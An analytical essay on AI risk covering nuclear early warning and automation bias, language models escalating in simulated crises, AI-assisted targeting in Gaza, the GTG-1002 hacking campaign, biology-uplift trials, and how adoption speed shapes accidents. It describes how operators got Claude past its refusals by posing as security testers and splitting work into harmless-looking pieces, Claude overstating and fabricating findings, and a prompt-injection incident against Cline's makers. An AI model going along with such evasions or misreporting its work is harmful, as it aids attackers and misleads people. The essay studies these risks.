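The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could launch a partly automatic nuclear strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to send the launch orders. Perimeter shows that a government may choose to automate part of the decision to launch if it fears losing its leaders in a first strike, whatever the state of the technology.

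### The value of a reliable human check

Suppose a nuclear power has one serious false alarm every five years, and each time there is a 1 per cent chance that the human checks fail and leaders accept the warning. The checks would fail once in 500 years on average. If automation bias raised the chance to 10 per cent, they would fail once in 50 years. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates, and a failed check would not always lead to a launch.

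AI might also make false alarms rarer, so the table combines the two effects.

| Serious false alarms | Chance that human checks fail | Average time between failures | Chance of a failure within 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in 5 years | 1% | 500 years | 10% |
| One in 5 years | 10% | 50 years | 65% |
| One in 10 years | 10% | 100 years | 41% |
| One in 50 years | 10% | 500 years | 10% |

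If people become ten times as likely to accept a false alarm, AI has to prevent nine in ten false alarms to keep the risk the same.

We can't tell from the historical record which failure rate is closer to the truth. Officers handled all five threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 without disaster, but if the checks had failed 10 per cent of the time, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance of getting through five alarms safely. Experiments on doctors show that wrong advice from a machine can make people less accurate, but we can't infer from them how much it would affect missile officers, who train for false alarms.

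Several levels of checking help only if they are at least partly independent. If each of three levels independently fails to recognise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, all three will fail together once in 1,000 false alarms. With a false alarm every five years, that is once in 5,000 years. If the people at all three levels read the same AI-written assessment and all believe it or all doubt it, they will fail together once in 50 years, although just as many people are involved.

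### Whether AI could reduce false alarms

There is a good case for using AI to interpret sensor data. Operators have always had to balance the risk of missing a launch against the risk of reacting to a harmless heat source, and a system that distinguished launches from harmless sources more accurately would reduce both risks. It might have recognised the falling rocket body in October 1979 or the sunlight in 1983. It could also analyse the data faster, which matters because, by Gates's account, a president had between three and seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

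Fewer false alarms would also make a real warning more credible. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alerts.

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from a test scenario and a faulty chip respectively. The sensors were right both times, so better interpretation of their data would not have prevented the alarms. A simple program that compared outgoing warnings with the sensor data could have caught both errors, and NORAD added a similar check after June 1980. Developers would also have to train and test an AI system largely on simulated attacks, because nobody has sensor data from a real nuclear attack. They could measure how often it mistook sunlight or rocket debris for an attack, but they could only use simulations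 to estimate how it would perform in a war.

Even a much better system would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year and the system never misses one. With a false alarm every five years, about 0.5 per cent of its serious alarms would be real. If AI reduced false alarms to one in 50 years, about 5 per cent would be real. An officer who received one should still think it was probably false, but may find that hard to believe after seeing the system work perfectly for 20 years. In a severe crisis, a real attack would be more likely and dismissing the alarm would be more dangerous.

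Petrov had no such record to rely on, and an officer using AI might lack two of his three reasons for doubt. The officer would probably trust a mature system more than Petrov trusted his satellites. An AI system trained on realistic attack plans might also make a mistake that looked realistic, unlike the faulty chip, which reported that missiles had landed when nothing had exploded. The remaining reason would be the sensor evidence, which was decisive in both American cases.

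The design of the system therefore matters as much as its accuracy. If engineers add AI as a further assessment, and officers can still see the separate satellite and radar readings, it could reduce false alarms without removing the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. If AI merges all the readings into one assessment, officers may have nothing independent to compare it with, even though both designs keep a human in charge of the decision.

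### What governments have promised

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should stay under human control (The White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement together (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

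The American text devotes one sentence to the promise, without defining human control or explaining how either country could check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but it would be much harder for them to verify which software's output a general had read before advising his president.

American law is a little more specific. Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions three safeguards, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section's title, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins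 "Sense of Congress", which Congress normally uses for statements of opinion that courts cannot enforce.

The section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authority, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further in one respect, by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. But a duty officer who forwards an AI assessment without checking it would arguably satisfy that commitment.

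These promises rule out the simplest disaster, in which a computer launches missiles by itself. They do much less to prevent a president from personally ordering a launch because advisers believe and pass on a wrong AI assessment. By Gates's account, Brzezinski came close to giving similarly mistaken advice without any AI. A more useful promise would be to keep at least two independent sources of warning and show decision-makers the evidence from each. A government could adopt this rule even if its rivals did not, because it would still benefit from not starting a war by mistake.

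### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might also ask AI what to do about a warning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models in games where eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns. The copies chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

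All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, but they rarely chose nuclear attack. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so a government would be unlikely to use it as an adviser.

The models are now several generations old, and the experiment had no human players for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have escalated less. One model ran all eight countries in each game, so its habits could have reinforced one another. The games also had no real consequences. The study is best read as evidence that a model which behaves sensibly in conversation can behave differently when running a simulated government.

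It also tests a different failure from the false alarms, in which a warning system reports missiles that don't exist. An adviser can have all the facts right and still recommend a reckless response. The two failures would be most dangerous together. A test of that combination would give a model a false warning alongside blank sensor readings and check whether it detected the contradiction.

### AI-assisted targeting

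Choosing targets is a more routine military task than nuclear warning, and the best-known example of AI in targeting comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

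The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what the analysts did. Records of how long analysts spent on each case and how many recommendations they rejected would be much better evidence than written rules or one officer's recollection of how long he took, neither of which can settle the question.

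If the officer's 20 seconds were typical, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would not be militants. A reviewer who checked only that each target was a man would approve nearly all the men among them, so having a human decide each case would provide hardly any protection from the system's mistakes.

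Errors of this kind can kill thousands of people without approaching civilisation scale, because each strike requires a separate decision and has a local effect. They would be far more dangerous in a conflict between nuclear powers, where one wrong target could be a nuclear command post or a ship whose loss the other side would feel obliged to avenge. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was such an error, and officials had just enough time to catch it. A commander who may lose the target within minutes has less time to check the machine's recommendation and more reason to accept it.

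## Misuse of error-prone AI by attackers

Attackers don't need an institution's approval to use an unreliable AI system, and they can often discard its failures and try again. Whether the system is good enough for an attack depends mainly on how much they lose when an attempt fails, which is very little in most hacking and a lot in making biological weapons.

### Repeated attempts

If an AI-run attack works 2 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). If software makes the attempts unattended, the 98 per cent failure rate hardly matters to the attacker.

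This assumes that attempts are cheap, quick and hard to notice, and that they fail for unrelated reasons. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 100 independent attempts, no risk of getting caught | 87% |
| Each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign | 64% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 17% |
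| Each attempt takes two months and the attacker has five years | 45% |
| All 100 attempts are on one target, and only 2% of targets have the weakness | 2% |

The last row shows why unreliable AI helps some attackers much more than others. A criminal willing to rob any company can try 100 of them and have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one with the weakness, but a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry gains nothing by trying the same method on it 100 times.

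An attacker also has to know when he has succeeded, and one success has to be enough. Both conditions are usually met when stealing a database. But to cause civilisation-scale harm, a cyberattack would probably have to disable power or water in many countries at about the same time, and the first success would alert the other targets. If an attacker needs to disable ten particular power networks and has a 50% chance with each, his chance of disabling all ten is about 1 in 1,000. He needs reliable tools for that kind of attack.

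### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of AI-run hacking. In September 2025 the company noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it.

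People chose the targets, and copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude's training should have made it refuse. But the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they gave Claude the work in small pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

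That percentage doesn't include the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had first built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. So AI let a few skilled hackers do the work of a larger team, but it didn't replace them.

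The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. (CyberScoop opens its article by saying that the group breached at least 30, but that figure is the number of targets.) If a handful means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. A hospital would not keep a tool that failed this often, but the spies may have been satisfied with it, because the victims included government agencies and large technology companies.

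Claude also made things up. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic says that the operators had to check its results carefully, and that this is still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude's errors probably slowed the campaign, but they didn't stop it. Some were easy to catch, since anyone can test a password by trying to log in, whereas a welfare office that receives a false debt calculation has no such quick test.

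Outside experts complained that they couldn't check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that would let other organisations see whether the same group had attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had stepped in.

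Others doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested the hackers wanted the publicity.

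The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore depends on the account of Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits from a reputation for powerful models. Its claim that the AI fabricated findings is easier to believe, because it makes the product look worse.

### Less skilled attackers

Some of the later evidence comes from outside Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division reported that a Russian-speaking hacker with limited technical ability had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries in five weeks (Krebs on Security, 2026). He mostly looked for devices with weak passwords and moved on to easier targets when he met good defences. As in the repeated-attempts calculation, he could fail against some targets and still succeed by trying many. Amazon concluded that AI had made him more efficient and let him attack at a larger scale,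 but had not made him more skilled.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A shared supplier can expose many organisations to a single theft, just as it can spread an accidental fault among them.

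Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical misuse. It also sees only the use of its own models, and only what it detects. (The AI agents that entered outside systems without authorisation in 2026 are a separate problem, because nobody had directed them to attack those targets.)

The damage in the cyber cases was mostly theft, extortion and spying. The closest to a physical threat was at an energy company, where the criminals claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. Even that would be far less harmful than the months-long power cuts across many countries that a civilisation-scale attack would probably require.

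### Why biology is different

A single successful attack could do far more harm in biology, because an infectious disease spreads on its own. But each attempt is slow and expensive, and may attract attention. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

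In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

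Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people completed all three tasks, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

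They therefore combined the results from all the tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further through the procedures, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though that gap could also be due to chance.

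The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. If each beginner has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 of them working independently have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. But the police are much more likely to notice a plot with 20 members and a well-stocked laboratory than a program guessing passwords.

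The models dated from mid-2025, however, and the newest came out during the trial. Their age is the trial's most important limitation for judging present risk. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and no published trial of this kind appears to have used models from 2026.

Models help far more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The remaining barrier may be manual skill, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, which fits this explanation.

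Bad advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, held participants back. The research group SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues report that participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A beginner usually can't tell bad advice from good, and may not find out for days that an experiment has failed, or why.

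So AI's unreliability may protect people from biological misuse, at least by beginners. Once AI systems are reliable enough to do important work properly, the risk of accidents should fall, but the risk of misuse could rise because beginners would get better advice.

### What developers say about newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model fell short of CB-2. But Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2.

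The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the version for general use, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain biological and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, and its decision relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts. The judgements on Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are also the company's own. They may well be right, but the public cannot check much of the evidence.

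*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two tests that OpenAI designed and published. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and in the other it tries to invent new methods for computational biology. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, used a simulation with harmless organisms to test how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out alone. This evidence is useful, but the simulation leaves out the handling of real cells and equipment. None of the three tests measures whether a person could make a weapon with the model's help.

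Tests of beginners are also weak evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise bad advice and already have laboratories. In September Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used its models for work that could support either medicine or weapons, including studies of bird flu and toxins. The researchers had hidden their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer its service there. The company did not claim that they intended harm, and said the cases weren't evidence of an imminent attack. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

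A single company's refusal may achieve little. In one of the five cases, a platform that gave researchers access to Claude sent the requests Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. People can also download "open-weight" models and run them on their own machines, where the developer can no longer enforce any safeguards. RAND tested several of these models and found that they were close to the leading models in ability and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

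### Narrow ability and the defenders' reply

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI with expertise in just one dangerous field is enough to cause disaster. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon, for example, only needs an AI that is good at biology. The article predicts that if AI systems remain excellent at some tasks and poor at others, the first risks to whole societies will come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

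This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence. But unlike the toddler's gun, a model that knows a great deal about viruses isn't a complete weapon, because someone still has to do the work that the model can't. The claim is therefore stronger for a trained team that lacks one particular skill than for a beginner who lacks nearly all of them.

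*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written for War on the Rocks by someone who works on AI and bioengineering, takes a similar middle position. It argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that the tools can't invent a virus from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make one. In the related task of designing proteins, it says, the main advance has been that more of the designs work. In the repeated-attempts calculation, if the success rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the average number of designs that someone must make and test falls from 50 to five. That reduction matters much more in a laboratory than it does to a hacker whose attempts were already almost free.

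Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, accept much of this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They usually argue that AI will spread slowly because organisations take a long time to change, but they concede that this doesn't hold attackers back. They reply that defenders get the same tools. Free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have existed for years, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers.

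They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities out of attackers' hands for long. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. They think restrictions would delay wider access by a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures for computer security include paying people to report flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power companies test their defences. Measures for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. All of these would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

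The history of software supports them, up to a point. As they admit, the change was painful, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. The older tools also only found flaws, whereas the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign carried out the rest of the attack too. The argument that defenders gain the same advantage is weaker still in biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in an afternoon, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people. Delaying attackers' access by even a few months could be valuable there if governments used the time to prepare.

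### The speed that matters for misuse

Attackers can start using a new model on the day it comes out, so how quickly misuse becomes dangerous depends largely on how quickly defenders respond. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and releases a fix on the same day. Attackers need two weeks to work out how to use the flaw, and a hospital takes 26 weeks to install the fix, so the hospital is vulnerable for 24 weeks. If AI lets attackers use the flaw immediately, the hospital is vulnerable for only two weeks longer. But if the hospital installs the fix in 13 weeks, it is vulnerable for just those 13 weeks, even against the faster attackers.

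Faster attackers make a bigger difference to organisations that install fixes quickly. A technology company that installs the fix in three weeks is vulnerable for one week if attackers work at their old speed and for three if they work at the new one. It therefore has a strong reason to automate its defences, and probably has the staff to do it. The hospital has fewer such staff, and hospitals can be very slow to change software, as some were with Epic's sepsis tool.

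Caution about adopting AI therefore has mixed effects. A hospital can avoid an AI system's mistakes by waiting to let it diagnose patients, but the hospital is easier to attack if it also delays improving its computer security.

Rapid adoption of AI doesn't always make defenders safer, because a new AI assistant can itself be a weak point. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or message that the assistant reads, and it may follow them. Krebs on Security reports that an attacker did this to an AI system used by the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, and that thousands of computers ended up with another AI agent their owners hadn't asked for. Those owners lost control of their machines because a software maker had relied too heavily on an AI system.

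In biology, the defenders who need to move quickly are mostly governments and suppliers. The United States has introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND recommends combining controls on information and materials with early detection and rapid response, because an attacker may get past any one of them. DNA screening, for example, does little good if a customer refused by one supplier can place the same order with a foreign supplier that doesn't screen.

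## How the speed of adoption changes the harm

AI accidents usually take longer than attacks to become large, because institutions have to adopt a faulty system before its errors can hurt many people. The number of institutions using the system when someone stops the fault depends on how fast it spreads and how long the correction lag is.

### A simple model

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The logistic curve describes this S-shaped path, with the ratio of users to non-users growing by the same percentage every year.

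Suppose that a fault begins to do harm when 5 per cent of institutions use a system, so there is one user for every 19 non-users. By the time 50 per cent use it, there is one user for every non-user, and the ratio has grown 19-fold. If that takes T years, and people find and stop the fault L years after it begins to do harm, the share of institutions using the system at that point is:

share exposed = 1 / (1 + 19^(1 − L/T))

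If L is two years and T is 20 years, then 19^0.9 is about 14.2 and the share is 1/15.2, or 6.6 per cent. If T is two years, the exponent is zero and the share is 50 per cent. The table gives the share for other values.

| Years from 5% to 50% adoption | Fault stopped after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 8.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 15% | 36% |
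| 2 | 19% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | over 99% |

The result depends only on the ratio of the correction lag, L, to the adoption time, T, so halving the lag protects as many institutions as doubling the adoption time.

Fast adoption exposes 7.6 times as many institutions (50 per cent rather than 6.6 per cent), but harm increases by less because many of them have only just started using the system. If harm is proportional to how long each institution has used it, fast adoption does about 3.8 times as much harm over the two years.

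The model also covers only faults already in the system as it spreads. CrowdStrike's fault came in an update to a product customers already had, so how quickly they had adopted it made no difference.

### Earlier discovery and weaker fallback

The model assumes that the correction lag is the same however many people use the system. In practice, wider use may reveal a fault sooner. Suppose people notice the fault only once it has done a certain amount of harm, which takes two years when adoption is slow. When adoption is fast, the same amount builds up in just over a year, so fast adoption does no extra harm before the fault is noticed. By then, 20 per cent of institutions are using the system, compared with the 50 per cent that would be using it after two years.

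If officials take another year to stop the fault after its discovery, adoption rises to about 7.6 per cent in the slow case and 52 per cent in the fast one. Newspapers reported Robodebt's faults almost three years before the government stopped it, so a large part of the lag can come after discovery.

As adoption rises, it may also become harder to cover for a failed system. If its users can't work without it, the institutions that don't use it have to take on their work. Assuming all institutions are the same size, at 6.6 per cent adoption each non-user has about 7 per cent more work. At 50 per cent, each has twice its normal work, and at 80 per cent, five times. Hospitals could probably cope with the first increase but not the other two, so harm may grow much faster than the number of users.

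One advantage of fast adoption is that a larger share of the institutions using the system adopted it recently and may still have their old staff and skills. After two years, 37 per cent of users have had the system for over a year in the fast case, compared with 87 per cent in the slow case. Recent adopters lose this advantage if they bought the system to dismiss those staff at once, as the architecture firm does in titotal's story.

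### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists, expect dangerous work to stay near the top of the table. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption and diffusion of those products as separate stages. Each stage takes time, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not lead to a sudden change in hospitals or courts.

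Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to predict how a more complex model will behave outside a test.

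They also point out that nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had done little to raise productivity, because factories gained little from them until owners reorganised the buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each stage of road testing safe before attempting a larger one.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that a system would have to prove itself on less critical tasks long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If organisations always worked this way, the argument for civilisation-scale accidents would fail at its third step, in which they adopt AI for important work before they know its faults. Waymo did, but Australia's government expanded Robodebt without properly evaluating its trials, and hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis tool before outsiders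 had tested it. Both systems used simple methods, like most of those on the list of 50. The list is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt complex AI, but they can be quick to adopt automation that nobody has tested properly.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they studied the most cautious users, but that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted.

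The reply contrasts two ways AI can enter a hospital. To install a sepsis tool, managers hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to their records and train the staff. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing, and the hospital may never have made a decision about it. One of the group's members, a doctor near San Francisco, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues do this regularly.

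The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. An official could get a national policy from a chatbot in one sitting, which would barely show up in a survey of working hours.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, makes a related objection. It accepts that institutions are slow, but argues that this is a fact about institutions and doesn't make the technology normal. That may be a good reply in a debate about whether AI resembles electricity, but the speed of institutions is what matters for accidents caused by overreliance, because even a powerful system can't cause them until ministries or hospitals rely on it.

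There is independent evidence that individuals use AI without their employers' approval. CNN reports that many doctors use unauthorised chatbots, known as "shadow AI", and that some upload patient records to them. In a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, 47 per cent said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was "still evolving", and only 8 per cent said it was clear and they understood the rules.

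A doctor who consults a chatbot privately also has to supply all the facts. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making* (2024) describes a test by Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the publisher Wolters Kluwer. He asked a chatbot how to treat an imaginary patient's urinary infection and deliberately left out that she was pregnant. It recommended antibiotics that could harm a fetus. Software connected to her records might have had that information.

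### The survey of doctors

The AI Futures Project's most striking figure, that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, comes from a survey of only 107 doctors, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The American Hospital Association says the survey was open only to doctors who already used general-purpose language models. It therefore found that 76 per cent of those users consulted the models on clinical decisions, but did not measure how many doctors were users. Nearly all of them (97 per cent) said that they checked the answers in some way.

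Broader surveys give much lower figures for this kind of use. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey*, 21 per cent of 840 doctors used AI to support clinical decisions and 54 per cent didn't use it in their practice. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports on a newer American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 doctors. It found that 81 per cent used AI at work, but only 17 per cent used it to help with diagnosis. More used it to summarise research (39 per cent) or to write notes and care plans (30 per cent).

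In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the AMA's earlier surveys found about 11 per cent of doctors using AI to help with diagnosis in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024. They consider a second opinion from a chatbot a reasonable use, since even an unreliable system can point out a mistake that a doctor then confirms. They also expect malpractice claims and professional rules to stop most doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

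The AI Futures Project was right that chatbots have reached doctors quickly, but wrong about how many doctors use them for the riskiest tasks. The rise from 12 to 17 per cent suggests this use is growing faster than it was. Doctors may also underestimate how much AI affects them. In figures from the consultancy Bain, reported in eMarketer's *Doctors use search more than AI for drug information*, 57 per cent of doctors asked AI about drugs at least occasionally, but only 3 per cent said it strongly influenced their treatment decisions. That could mean they use it with care or don't notice its influence.

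### The tariff formula of April 2025

The AI Futures Project's other important example is the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. It cites press reports that AI plausibly determined the rates.

To set each country's tariff, officials divided the 2024 US deficit in goods trade with that country by the value of the goods imported from it, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs*. The published formula also includes numbers for how strongly imports respond to prices (4) and how much of a tariff reaches consumers (0.25), but these multiply to 1 and so don't change the result. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $60 billion, the deficit would be $40 billion and the result 40 per cent. Trump announced tariffs of about half the calculated figure, with a minimum of 10 per cent,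 so this country's tariff would be about 20 per cent.

Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) notes that nothing in the formula represents foreign barriers to American exports, although the White House claimed to have calculated them. *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that the formula also contained an error.

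After the announcement, people on X noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok would all suggest a version of this calculation when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits. The Verge, a technology news site, tried it and got much the same result. Crouse (2025), in *Were the White House's Tariffs Calculations Done By AI*, reported that all four chatbots gave the same formula. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* (2025) called the use of AI the "best guess so far" for where the formula came from.

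Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, denied a few days later that AI was used to calculate the tariffs (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs*). Asked why the list included the Heard and McDonald Islands, which have no permanent human population, he said the government had left nowhere out so that other countries couldn't avoid the tariffs by sending goods through an exempt territory.

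The AI Futures Project is at least partly wrong to write that the government refused to explain who had calculated the tariffs or how. *How Are Trump's Tariff Rates Calculated* (2025) reports that White House officials credited the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The Office of the US Trade Representative published the formula and explained that working out the full effect of each country's trade policies would be "complex, if not impossible" (quoted in Confino, 2025). The National Taxpayers Union, citing news reports, adds that officials had produced several formulas that accounted for trade barriers, but Trump chose the simple one instead.

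The chatbots' agreement is weak evidence that AI shaped the tariffs, because the testers asked for an easy method and dividing the deficit by imports is a very easy one. A hurried economist might well have thought of it without help. A dated draft, a record of someone's conversation with a chatbot, or testimony from a person who worked on the tariffs would be stronger evidence, but none of these reports includes any. Lutnick's denial doesn't settle the matter either, since a junior official could have used a chatbot without telling him. AI may have shaped the tariffs, but this is unproven, so they shouldn't count as a known case of a government relying on it.

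### Breadth, hours, authority and fallback

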